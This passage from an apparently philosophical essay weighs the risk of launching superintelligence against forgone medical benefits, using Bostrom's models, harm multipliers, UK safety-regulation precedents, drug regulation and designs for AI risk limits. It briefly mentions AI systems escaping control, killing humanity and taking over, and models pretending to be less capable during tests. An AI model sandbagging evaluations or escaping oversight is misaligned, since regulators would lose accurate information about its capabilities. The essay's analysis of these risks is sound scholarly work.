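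(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom also considers how good the extra years would be. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

Nothing in this model depends on who causes a death, which is why the same arithmetic would approve of killing 97% of people to extend the lives of the rest. A harm multiplier adds the missing distinction. Bostrom doesn't use one, so the following calculation only borrows his figures to illustrate its effect. A successful launch gives each person 1,360 extra years, and a failed one takes away the 40 years they already had. If developers do the second kind of harm, and a halt merely allows people to miss the first kind of benefit,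 someone who accepts a multiplier k launches only when

(1 − x) × 1,360 > k × x × 40,

which means that x must be below 34/(34 + k).

If k is 2, roughly the weight parents gave to deaths from the vaccine in Baron and Ritov's experiment, the limit is 94%. It falls to about 77% when k is 10, 25% when k is 100, and 3.3% when k is 1,000. Aaronson's limit of 2% requires a k of nearly 1,700, and a limit of one in a million requires about 34 million. Quinn, Woollard and Scheffler all give reasons to think k is greater than 1, but none of their arguments comes close to justifying 34 million.

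The consequentialist can therefore say that a strict limit is enormously wasteful. If the risk is 1%, never launching spares each person an expected loss of 0.4 years, or just under five months, but denies them an expected gain of 1,346 years.

This argument depends heavily on how much people stand to gain. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, x must be below 1/(1 + 2k). A multiplier k of 10 then brings the limit below 5%, and a multiplier of about 25 brings it down to Aaronson's 2%. So two people who agree completely about the ethics of killing can disagree about the limit if one expects better medicine than the other.

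With a large multiplier, a lot also depends on how people classify an act. If a halt counted as doing harm, k would apply to both sides and cancel, and the limit would go back to 97%. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* points out that if the phone call in McMahan's accountant case counted as killing, people should think twice before setting up automatic payments to charity. At k = 1,000, a philosopher who came to see that call as killing would have to count the death a thousand times more heavily. Few people are confident enough about such borderline cases to let so much depend on them.

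### Launching later

Besides launching today or never launching, people could wait for safety research to reduce the risk, though some of them would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model of this choice, the yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and safety research reduces that probability at a rate r = −ln(1 − g), where g is the fraction by which the risk falls each year.

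Suppose the launch takes place t years from now. The chance that a person is still alive by then is S = exp(−m₀t), and the chance that the launch kills everyone is P = p₀ × exp(−rt). The person's expected remaining years are

E = (1 − S)/m₀ + S × (1 − P)/m₁.

The first term covers the years before the launch and the second the years after it. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best delay:

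t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, the quantity in brackets is about 1.07, and the best delay is 0.67 years, or eight months. By then the risk has fallen only to 18.6%. In the model, waiting another year would reduce it by nearly two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die before the launch.

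A multiplier lengthens the delay because it makes a failed launch worse. In the formula, it multiplies the quantity in brackets by (34 + k)/35. The table below gives the results and the limits from the simpler model. The last column gives expected value with no extra weight on harm, so it shows how much the multiplier reduces expected value.

| Multiplier k | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 60 years | Best delay (20% risk, falling by a tenth a year) | Expected remaining years with that delay |
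|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% | 0.7 years | 1,121 |
| 10 | 77% | 4.8% | 2.8 years | 1,113 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% | 13.4 years | 964 |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.05% | 32.8 years | 635 |

A multiplier of 10 reduces each person's expected years by less than 1%. With a multiplier of 100, a defender of the asymmetry could insist that the risk fall below 5%, and the loss would still be only about 14%. The asymmetry reduces expected years much less here than in the choice between now and never, because people who wait still get most of the benefit.

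A limit of one in a million would lead to far worse expected outcomes. At the same rate of progress, the risk would take 116 years to fall that far. In the model, only about one in eighteen of the people now alive would still be living by then, so for nearly everyone alive today the limit would have the same effect as a permanent ban.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With a constant death rate of 2.5%, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8%. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people die old, and most people alive today are not old yet. Using 0.8% for m₀ lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years, even without a multiplier. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since people would age while they waited, but much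 closer to a decade than to eight months. A multiplier of 10 would still add about two years to the delay, and a multiplier of 100 would add about thirteen.

At least in this case, much of the conflict between expected outcomes and caution disappears once we assume a realistic death rate. A consequentialist who cares only about people now alive and believes safety research is progressing steadily should want to wait about ten years.

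### What the figures assume

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He considers the figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the models assume that everyone gets the extra years. One commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires did. If 3,000 people lived to 1,400 and everyone else lived a normal lifespan, life expectancy would rise by a few hours, which is too little to justify much risk.

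The models also leave out fates worse than death. Several commenters worried about a world in which a few people control superintelligence and can do whatever they like to everyone else. If a launch that kills no one is likely to lead to such a world, it can count as a success in the models and still be a disaster for most people.

The best delay also depends on how people value future years. Bostrom reruns the case of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years, because the centuries after a launch count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, he recommends launching at once. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already have, the best delay rises to 1.1 years. All these results use the death rate of 2.5%, so a realistic rate would probably lengthen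 these delays as well.

Safety research may progress unevenly. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore often recommends moving quickly until that point, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would then depend on the company or government that controls the system at the time. If competitors are close behind, or if the system can already escape, waiting until then to pause may be too late.

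The expected loss from waiting would also be much smaller if medicine improved in the meantime. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch. He models such improvements separately but doesn't estimate how likely they are. A commenter reasonably complained about the missing estimate, since Bostrom estimates the effects of so much else and admits that medical progress could change the timing considerably. Narrower AI systems might contribute to such a breakthrough, though Bostrom notes that new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world.

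A real halt might do worse than the ideal delay in the models. Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, or companies might move to countries with laxer rules. Computer chips might keep improving during the halt, so that AI advances more suddenly when it ends. A temporary halt might also become permanent. A consequentialist has to include these possibilities in the expected outcome. But they are no reason to apply a multiplier of 1, because someone who accepts the asymmetry should also avoid a halt that would increase the risk.

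Bostrom concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström considers such qualifications a way of avoiding responsibility, since a reader who skips them will come away with a case for rushing. He also thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and Bostrom has left future generations to later work that may never appear. The qualification is logically correct, but Bostrom still calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is true only on one view of what matters.

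### When consequentialists are stricter

Consequentialism doesn't always favour building. Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk are reason enough for a consequentialist to oppose a chatbot that would only make office work faster, even without the asymmetry. Because that conclusion depends on the benefit being small, the calculation supports a strict limit for most products but not for the one Bostrom has in mind.

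The result changes if people who don't exist yet also count. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future people. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive today. A consequentialist who gives each possible future person the same weight as a living one should be willing to let everyone alive today die of old age if the delay would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. That is a stricter position than most deontologists hold. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that a very long delay can be best from this impersonal point of view if it makes extinction less likely.

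If humanity could spread through space, the number of future people might be so large that even a risk of one in 10³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy for this argument but no longer relies on it. He observes that nobody could cross a street if they took such calculations literally. He also finds it odd to argue about people who might live a million years from now when AI may kill everyone by 2030.

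A consequentialist doesn't have to go that far, since even a small concern for future generations makes the delay much longer. One reader reran Bostrom's timing model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years, so the sacrifice isn't very painful. A harm multiplier would have to be about 70 to produce the same delay. Another commenter pointed out that if earlier generations had followed the model, they would have risked humanity's survival for any faint chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now.

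Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the exclusive focus on existing people, but regards it as one component of a more plausible view, or as one party in a "moral parliament". He also argued that governments in practice spend far more on their present citizens than on possible people in the distant future. That seems true, but a government can spend little on its citizens' great-grandchildren and still think it would be monstrous to prevent them from existing.

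### Barnett's case against delay

Barnett denies that concern for future generations gives an impartial consequentialist a clear reason to delay AI. An asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to have a future, but AI systems that killed humanity and took over might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. Barnett thinks that people who assume this would be a catastrophe for the long-term future are favouring their own species. The deaths of everyone now alive would still be terrible, but the reason is concern for existing people, who also die when cures come late.

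This argument requires strong assumptions about AI. A civilisation of machines that felt nothing might be worth nothing, however long it lasted. Barnett replies that such a civilisation might also be better than a human one, so the uncertainty favours neither side. But the numbers are so large that if a human future is better on average by one part in a thousand, a one-in-a-million risk still puts the equivalent of ten million future lives at stake. Barnett's argument therefore holds only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value, or if the AI future is better. Somebody who is unsure which is better has no reason to hurry for the sake of future generations, and has a reason to wait if they could learn the answer in the meantime.

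The argument about existing people is more persuasive. Barnett imagines that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and that pausing for ten years would halve that chance. The one-point reduction would avert 80 million expected deaths. But if about 68 million people die each year, and AI could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths. On a straightforward count, pausing is much worse than not pausing.

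The asymmetry could plausibly reverse an 8.5-fold difference. If AI developers would cause the 80 million expected deaths, and a pause would only allow the other 680 million, anyone who accepts a multiplier above 8.5 should favour the pause. That is far lower than the multiplier of 34 million that a one-in-a-million limit required. These figures also overstate the case against a pause, because the first cures would take time to develop and distribute, so AI would not have saved everyone who died during the ten years. If it would have saved half of them, a multiplier above 4.25 would be enough.

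Barnett's example also assumes a rather ineffective pause, which reduces the risk by one percentage point in ten years, or a tenth of a point per year. With 68 million deaths a year, a pause breaks even on a straightforward count if it reduces the risk by about 0.85 points per year. Someone who starts with Häggström's double-digit risk and expects a pause to reduce it by a tenth of its current level each year will therefore favour a pause without any multiplier, while someone who expects the same rate of decline but starts at 2% will need one. Deep uncertainty makes it hard to say who is right, so a consequentialist can't simply assume that the rule against doing harm leads to more deaths.

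Perhaps most people would side with Barnett about future generations. A commenter who defended Bostrom's focus on the living cited falling birth rates, people's political focus on present concerns, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants didn't find human extinction "uniquely bad" when asked a simple, unqualified question. A critic replied that any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Both could be right, because people can want humanity to continue without being willing to give up much of their own lives for it. The reader's calculation suggests that they wouldn't have to give up much.

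### Can the stakes switch the constraint off?

Many deontologists who say that Foot's judge must not frame one innocent man to save five hostages would change their minds if the rioters were going to kill a million people. Threshold deontology, on which constraints give way when the stakes are high enough, seems to let consequentialists win the argument about AI easily. Disease and old age kill 62 million people a year, which is probably above any threshold a deontologist would accept. If the constraint gives way at that point, the decision depends on expected outcomes alone.

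But the threshold has to depend on how many people an act would save for each person it would kill, not only on how many it would save. Suppose the judge could save a million hostages by having 900,000 innocent people executed. A million lives are at stake, as before, but hardly anyone who rejects consequentialism would approve.

By that measure, the stakes of launching AI aren't unusually favourable. If a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of saving everyone from disease, it saves at most four people for every expected death, while the judge would have saved five. So a constraint strong enough to rule out the judge's act may also rule out such a launch, even though billions of lives are at stake, because increasing the deaths and the lives saved in proportion doesn't change the ratio. If the constraint required 1,000 people to be saved for every expected death,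 the risk would have to be below about 0.1%. If it required a million, the risk would have to be below about one in a million.

The ratio favors launching more strongly if it counts years instead of lives. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch adds 34 times as many years as a failed one destroys, so at a 20% risk, a launch gives people an expected 136 extra years for each year it takes away. A defender of the constraint could reply that a person's claim against being killed doesn't become weaker because somebody else could live for fourteen centuries. But each person here could gain those centuries as well as lose 40 years, which isn't true of the judge's victim. As with the people in the suitcases, a deontologist has to decide whether that makes a difference. If it does, then even though the developer still hasn't asked for anyone's consent, the comparison with the judge is too harsh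 on the developer.

Even a fixed ratio has strange consequences. If killing were allowed only when it saved at least 1,000 people for each person killed, it would be wrong to kill ten million people to save the other seven billion on Earth, since that would save only 700 for each person killed. Many people would make an exception here because humanity's survival is at stake. With AI, humanity's survival is usually a reason not to launch, since launching puts it at risk. It would be a reason to launch only if humanity were more likely to die out without advanced AI, as Aaronson fears.

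Critics complain that any threshold is arbitrary. Cook argues in a thesis that one can find thresholds "by democratic appeal to people's commonsense moral intuitions". Asking the public is appealing when a policy endangers everyone. But intuitions about killing one person to save a hundred or a thousand come from simple, vivid cases, and the framing experiments give some reason to doubt them even there. They are probably less reliable about a small chance of extinction. Most people might accept one threshold in a survey, but a different one if the survey described the same launch in terms of the people it would save.

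Larry Alexander objects that threshold deontology treats people as resources to be used up for others once the threshold is passed. A defender can answer that the constraint still applies then, although other reasons outweigh it. The people harmed can still rightly complain if the agent could have averted the disaster with less harm. If the judge could save the million hostages by stalling the rioters for an hour, he would have to do that instead of hanging anyone.

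For AI, the equivalent of stalling is to wait while the risk falls. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth in a year, to 18%, a year's delay averts 160 million expected deaths and allows at most 62 million that AI could have prevented, so the decision is to wait whether or not the constraint still holds. Once the risk reaches about 8%, another year would avert only as many deaths as it allowed, and a consequentialist who counts lives would launch. A deontologist with a multiplier of 10 would keep waiting until the risk was below 0.8%, which would take another 22 years at the same rate of progress.

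The constraints against interfering with AI companies also have thresholds. Even if Hanser is right that a ban needs more justification than a refusal to help, high enough stakes can justify a ban, just as a government may break into a man's house to stop a fire that threatens the whole street. If the stakes are high enough to override people's claims against being put at risk of death, they are surely high enough to override a company's claim to use its computers as it likes.

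## Do established safety rules already treat imposed risks more strictly?

Regulators have limited the risks that factories, railways and nuclear power stations impose on people for decades. If they hold those risks to a higher standard than dangers people already face, a strict limit on AI risk would have precedents. But those precedents would support a distinction between doing and allowing harm only if the higher standard depends on who causes the harm. Regulators may instead be strict because the people exposed never agreed to the risk, because someone else profits from it, or because officials fear the blame.

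### Limits for workers and neighbours

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates dangers that arise from work. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions. If a risk is unacceptable, HSE would normally rule out the activity whatever its benefits. If it is tolerable, the activity may go ahead as long as the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. If it is broadly acceptable, HSE usually doesn't require further action to reduce it. The table compares the boundaries for risks of death with some actual death rates from the same document.

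| | Yearly chance of death |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit for members of the public on whom a risk is imposed | 1 in 10,000 |
| Level below which a risk is broadly acceptable, for both groups | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Whole UK population, all causes (1999) | 1 in 97 |
| Men aged 65 to 74, all causes (1999) | 1 in 36 |
| Road accidents (1999) | 1 in 16,800 |
| Accidents to construction workers (1996–2001) | 1 in 17,000 |

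HSE describes the boundaries as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. Still, the limits work much like a constraint. HSE traces such limits to the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so even a large benefit to other people doesn't normally justify exceeding them. It does make exceptions, for example when emergency crews take very high risks for a short time to save lives.

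The public's limit is ten times stricter than the workers'. The distinction between doing and allowing can't explain the difference, because the employer creates the danger in both cases. Consent and benefit explain it better, since workers chose the job and earn a wage from it, while people living nearby didn't choose the risk and aren't paid for it. HSE observes that people who willingly run high risks are "far less tolerant of risks imposed on them".

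The death rates in the table are better evidence for the asymmetry. About one person in a hundred dies each year. HSE would not let a factory impose that risk on its neighbours, yet nobody thinks the government breaks a similar rule by failing to reduce ordinary mortality to 1 in 10,000. British safety law also requires people who create a risk to protect others from it. This is what one would expect if doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it. A consequentialist can reply that the government can close a factory but cannot abolish old age. That explains present practice well, but it would no longer hold if Bostrom is right that superintelligence could prevent most deaths.

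HSE also advises against most new housing near chemical plants where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public, because refusing planning permission is cheap compared with making existing developments safer. So a regulator can be stricter about a new risk than an old one without thinking the difference matters morally. The same reasoning would favour stopping a dangerous AI system before hospitals and banks depend on it, but only if stopping it would sacrifice little, which Bostrom denies.

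A limit on each person's risk would be far too lax for a danger to everyone. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, on which the yearly chance that a major industrial site kills 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000. To extend this to other death tolls, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed that the highest tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths N:

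highest tolerable yearly chance = (1/5,000) × (50/N).

With N at eight billion, that gives about one in 800 billion. This figure isn't suitable for AI, because HSE designed the criterion for industrial sites and warns that it may not suit even a burst dam. But the criterion is consistent with MacAskill and Mogensen's point about the button, that any threshold has to fall as the number of possible victims rises.

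### Spending ten pounds to save one

A risk below the upper limit may still have to be reduced. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer may reject a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, not just somewhat greater than the benefit.

Nobody has defined "grossly" precisely. HSE tells its inspectors to judge each case separately, but publishes rules of thumb that go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, the cost may have to be up to three times the benefit before the employer can refuse a safety measure. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), repeats these factors and adds that a cost-benefit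 calculation can't settle the matter alone.

Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death every year, and a new containment system would halve that chance for 20 years. The system would prevent an expected 0.25 deaths a year, or five over the 20 years. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth about £5 million if we ignore discounting. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company should buy the system if it costs less than £5 million. If the inspector considers the risk high and applies a factor of 10, the company must buy it unless it costs more than £50 million.

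The factor works like the harm multiplier k because it leads a regulator to require safety measures that an unweighted calculation would not justify. Even a factor of 10 is far below the 34 million needed to justify a one-in-a-million limit on AI risk, using Bostrom's figures.

But HSE's factor compares deaths with money, not with other deaths as k does. The company's shareholders would probably have kept the £50 million, although it could have prevented 50 deaths elsewhere at £1 million each. Making them pay to protect the neighbours is much easier to defend than making a cancer patient wait for a cure.

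ONR also restricts which costs and benefits count. An operator can count its lost profits as a cost of safety, but not costs that fall outside its own undertaking. ONR also believes it has no authority to weigh national concerns such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". At this stage, therefore, the benefits the public would lose without a power station get little attention, while the danger to the public gets extra weight. This is stricter than a multiplier, but it comes from a division of labour in which ministers decide whether the country needs nuclear power and the regulator decides whether a particular plant is safe enough. An AI regulator with a similarly narrow remit could ignore forgone cures only if somebody else had the job of considering them.

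It is hard to tell whether the factors reflect the difference between doing and allowing. HSE took its £1 million from the appraisal of road safety schemes. A highway authority that used this figure without a factor would spend up to £5 million to prevent five deaths at a dangerous bend, a tenth of what the chemical company might have to spend to prevent five deaths among its neighbours. The authority mostly fails to prevent crashes that drivers cause, while the company creates its own danger, so the difference in spending fits the distinction between doing and allowing. It fits a principle of fairness just as well, because the company profits from the danger while the authority spends taxpayers' money. Neither idea explains why the factor for the public rises from 2 to 10 as the risk increases.

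The gross disproportion test may soon change. A government taskforce on nuclear regulation published its final report in November 2025. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, links one of the report's recommendations to the test and expects consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. The government is acting on all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

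### A thousand times safer?

People who think imposed risks deserve special treatment often cite a much larger number, the factor of roughly 1,000 from Chauncey Starr's *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969). Starr tried to find out how much risk the public will accept by studying how much it had already accepted. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between the benefits and dangers of technology by trial and error, so accident records would reveal people's preferences. He estimated the risk of death and the value of the benefits for several activities, then drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. From the gap between the curves, he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the acceptable risk grows with the cube of the benefit, so people would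 accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) points out that Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left them out and fitted a line to the other three points, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit instead of the third. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The two fitted lines crossed, so no single ratio separates them. Starr had also put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a person, while another reasonable method gave only about $100. Otway and Cohen thought that people do care whether they can avoid a risk, but they called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative.

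Another criticism concerns the assumption that past choices were satisfactory. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. In half of their judgements, participants said the activity should be safer. If people think the existing balance is wrong, accident records can't show what they find acceptable.

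The survey gave some support to Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. But Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that, besides voluntariness, people cared about whether a hazard was familiar, whether they could control it, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether its risks and benefits were fairly distributed. These features tend to go together. Activities that people regard as voluntary usually also seem controllable and well understood, so a difference that Starr attributed to choice may come from any of the other features.

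*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed, and involuntary risks still tended to be the ones people felt they couldn't control (a correlation of 0.80). But this time acceptable risk had no significant relation to benefit. Participants rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list and yet, on average, found the present level of risk from them about acceptable, so such answers are a poor basis for numerical limits.

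Even if Starr's ratio were accurate, it would not support judging imposed risks more strictly than forgone benefits. Starr distinguished risks people choose from risks they don't, and he put natural hazards on the same curve as electric power, although nobody imposes an earthquake on anyone. Many unchosen risks are ones that others merely fail to prevent. Neither the cancer patient nor her neighbour chose the danger she faces, so a dislike of involuntary risk counts both for and against a halt.

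### Late drugs and dangerous drugs

Drug regulation is a closer parallel to the dispute over AI because people can die whether the regulator approves a drug or refuses it. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and Häggström wants to place the same burden of proof on AI developers. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused malformed limbs in thousands of babies in other countries. Few American babies were affected because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

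Critics say that such caution also kills. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had harmed patients more by delaying or preventing good drugs than it had helped them by keeping out bad ones. During the AIDS epidemic, patients who expected to die before the trials ended protested outside the agency's headquarters, and the agency later created faster routes to approval. *Risk within reason* criticizes risk policy more generally, arguing that society often gives too much weight to "risks of commission rather than omission" and to hard-to-estimate risks from frontier technologies.

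Giving even slightly more than twice the weight to deaths caused by a drug can be enough to delay it. Suppose a new heart drug has a 90% chance of being good and saving 5,000 lives in the coming year, and a 10% chance of having a hidden defect that will kill 20,000 people before doctors notice. Another year of trials would show which it is. Approving the drug now saves an expected 4,500 lives and causes an expected 2,000 deaths, so someone who counts all deaths equally would approve it. A regulator who counts each death from the drug more than 2.25 times as heavily as a death from the untreated disease would wait.

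That extra weight is hard to defend by appealing to the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If the regulator approves a drug that turns out to be deadly, the manufacturer does the harm and the regulator at most enables it. If it refuses a good drug, it stops a willing company from supplying a willing patient, which Hanser would consider harder to justify than not helping. The regulator could answer, like Hosein's officer at the roadside, that it is protecting patients from a harm the manufacturer has no right to do. But the man lying in the road hadn't agreed to anything, whereas a dying patient may know the odds and want the drug. The babies injured by thalidomide had no such choice, which is one reason to be stricter about drugs that pregnant women might take.

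A better defence of the regulator is that patients can't give informed consent until somebody has tested the drug, and companies might not run expensive trials if they could sell drugs without them. This justifies demanding evidence, but it doesn't require counting a death from a drug more heavily than a death from disease. Fear of blame probably explains some of the remaining caution. The victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while hardly anyone can prove that a relative would have lived if a drug had arrived a year sooner. An official who wants to avoid a scandal therefore has a motive to wait even when more people will die as a result. That motive may explain why regulators act as if deaths from drugs counted for more, but it doesn't justify the asymmetry.

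Someone who agrees with the critics of drug regulation can consistently favour a strict limit on AI. People can decline an untested pill but not the risk of an AI catastrophe, and doctors can stop prescribing a pill that turns out to be dangerous.

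## May an AI risk limit contain the asymmetry, and in what form?

A regulator who accepts the asymmetry still has to turn it into a rule that officials can apply to a particular AI system. Four designs could do this, and a fifth leaves the asymmetry out.

A ceiling forbids any release whose risk exceeds a fixed level, however much good the system might do. HSE's upper limits for people living near a factory work roughly this way. A harm multiplier permits a release only if it would avert more than k times as many expected deaths as it would cause. A burden of proof keeps a system off the market until its developer has shown that the risk is acceptable. A requirement of public authorisation keeps it off the market until voters or their representatives approve. A symmetrical test permits any release that would avert more expected deaths than it would cause.

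### One release under five rules

Suppose a company has built a system that could cure many diseases. If the company releases it now and all goes well, the system will save 150 million people, about half of those who would otherwise die in the next five years. If things go badly, it will kill all eight billion people alive. The company could instead wait five years and do more safety work, which would remove the danger.

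Suppose first that everyone agrees the risk is 1%. Releasing now then causes 80 million expected deaths and saves about 149 million people (99% of 150 million), so the symmetrical test permits it. A multiplier of 10 raises the 80 million to 800 million and forbids the release, as would any multiplier above about 1.9. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 also forbids it, while a ceiling at Aaronson's 2% permits it.

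The burden of proof doesn't settle this case, because the company has already shown that the risk is 1% and the regulator still needs another rule to decide whether 1% is acceptable. Requiring authorisation blocks the release until the public approves, but well-informed voters could approve or reject it.

Suppose that experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 20% and nobody can show who is right. The expected deaths then lie between 8 million and 1.6 billion. The symmetrical test permits the release if the risk is below about 1.8%. That threshold is well inside the range, so the test gives no answer until somebody combines the estimates. If half the experts say 0.1% and half say 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, and the test forbids the release. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two figures, is about 1.4%, and the test permits it. An official's choice of averaging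 method would then decide whether eight billion people are exposed to the risk.

A multiplier of 10 lowers the cut-off to about 0.19%, which is still within the range of estimates, but the release now fails the test on both averages. With a multiplier of 19 or more, it fails even on the most optimistic estimate. A strong enough asymmetry can therefore settle a case that the symmetrical test leaves open, but no defence of the asymmetry gives a regulator a way to judge whether 19 is too high.

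The multiplier and the symmetrical test also depend on the figure of 150 million, which is just as open to dispute. If narrower AI systems would deliver half of those cures anyway, the symmetrical test's cut-off falls to about 0.9%. A ceiling requires only an estimate of the risk, but it too gives no answer when it falls within the range of estimates, as a 2% ceiling does here.

The burden of proof is useful here. When competent experts put the risk at 20%, the company can't show that it is below 2%, so it has to wait. Voters can also decide without an agreed figure, as a patient can when she consents to an experimental operation.

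| Design | Agreed risk of 1% | Estimates from 0.1% to 20% | Does it weigh forgone benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | Forbids | Forbids | Not case by case |
| Ceiling of 2% | Permits | No answer | Not case by case |
| Multiplier of 10 | Forbids | Forbids on either average, but not on the lowest estimate | Yes, with extra weight on harm |
| Burden of proof, with a 2% ceiling | Permits | Forbids until the evidence improves | Not case by case |
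| Public authorisation | Forbids until the public approves | Forbids until the public approves | Voters decide |
| Symmetrical test | Permits | Depends on the averaging method | Yes, equally |

A critic can object that the burden of proof could just as well fall on the other side. Regulators could let the company go ahead unless someone proves that the risk exceeds 2%, and since nobody can prove that either, the company would release the system. Under deep uncertainty, the default decides the outcome. The asymmetry gives a reason to put the burden on the company, because it implies that imposing a danger requires a justification that leaving an existing one in place does not.

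A developer must also be able to meet the burden, as the company in the example does after five years. If no evidence could satisfy the regulator, the rule would amount to a permanent ban, and patients would go on dying under it. Smith's test of whether a catastrophe would need a special explanation doesn't require an agreed probability, but even that test may be hard to pass. Häggström reports that when OpenAI revised its safety framework, it listed models' ability to pretend to be less capable during tests as one it was still studying and did not yet test for.

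### When to count the benefits

A ceiling that holds "whatever the benefit" sounds callous towards the people who need the cure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, remove some of this difficulty by separating how a threshold is defined from how it is used. Regulators should always take benefits into account when they define a threshold, and greater benefits justify a laxer one. A company then applies the threshold to a particular system without weighing the benefits again.

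On this view, a ceiling needn't contain the asymmetry. Regulators could set it with a symmetrical test, at the level where a typical release does as much good as harm. They could also set it with a multiplier, which would build the asymmetry into the number so that nobody applying the rule would have to mention it. The drawback is that one ceiling has to cover very different products. A ceiling of 1.8% would be right, on a symmetrical view, for the system in the example, but far too high for a chatbot that saves office workers some time.

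Other industries offer little help in choosing the number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators' accepted yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Maritime regulators have tried to be more systematic by calculating aviation's benefit per death, measured by airline revenue, and applying the same ratio to shipping. For AI, this method would leave out much of the benefit, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

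Koessler and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet estimate the risk well enough to base decisions directly on a risk threshold. They recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. For example, a company would first decide how large an increase in the chance of a biological attack is tolerable. It would then work out how much help with biology a model could give before exceeding that limit, and test its models for that ability. Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how many people it will kill. The company still has to judge which abilities bring which risks, but it does so before it has a finished product to sell.

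### What the European Union asks for

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, sets out a voluntary way to comply with these duties. The experts who led the drafting expected the duties to apply to only about five to fifteen providers.

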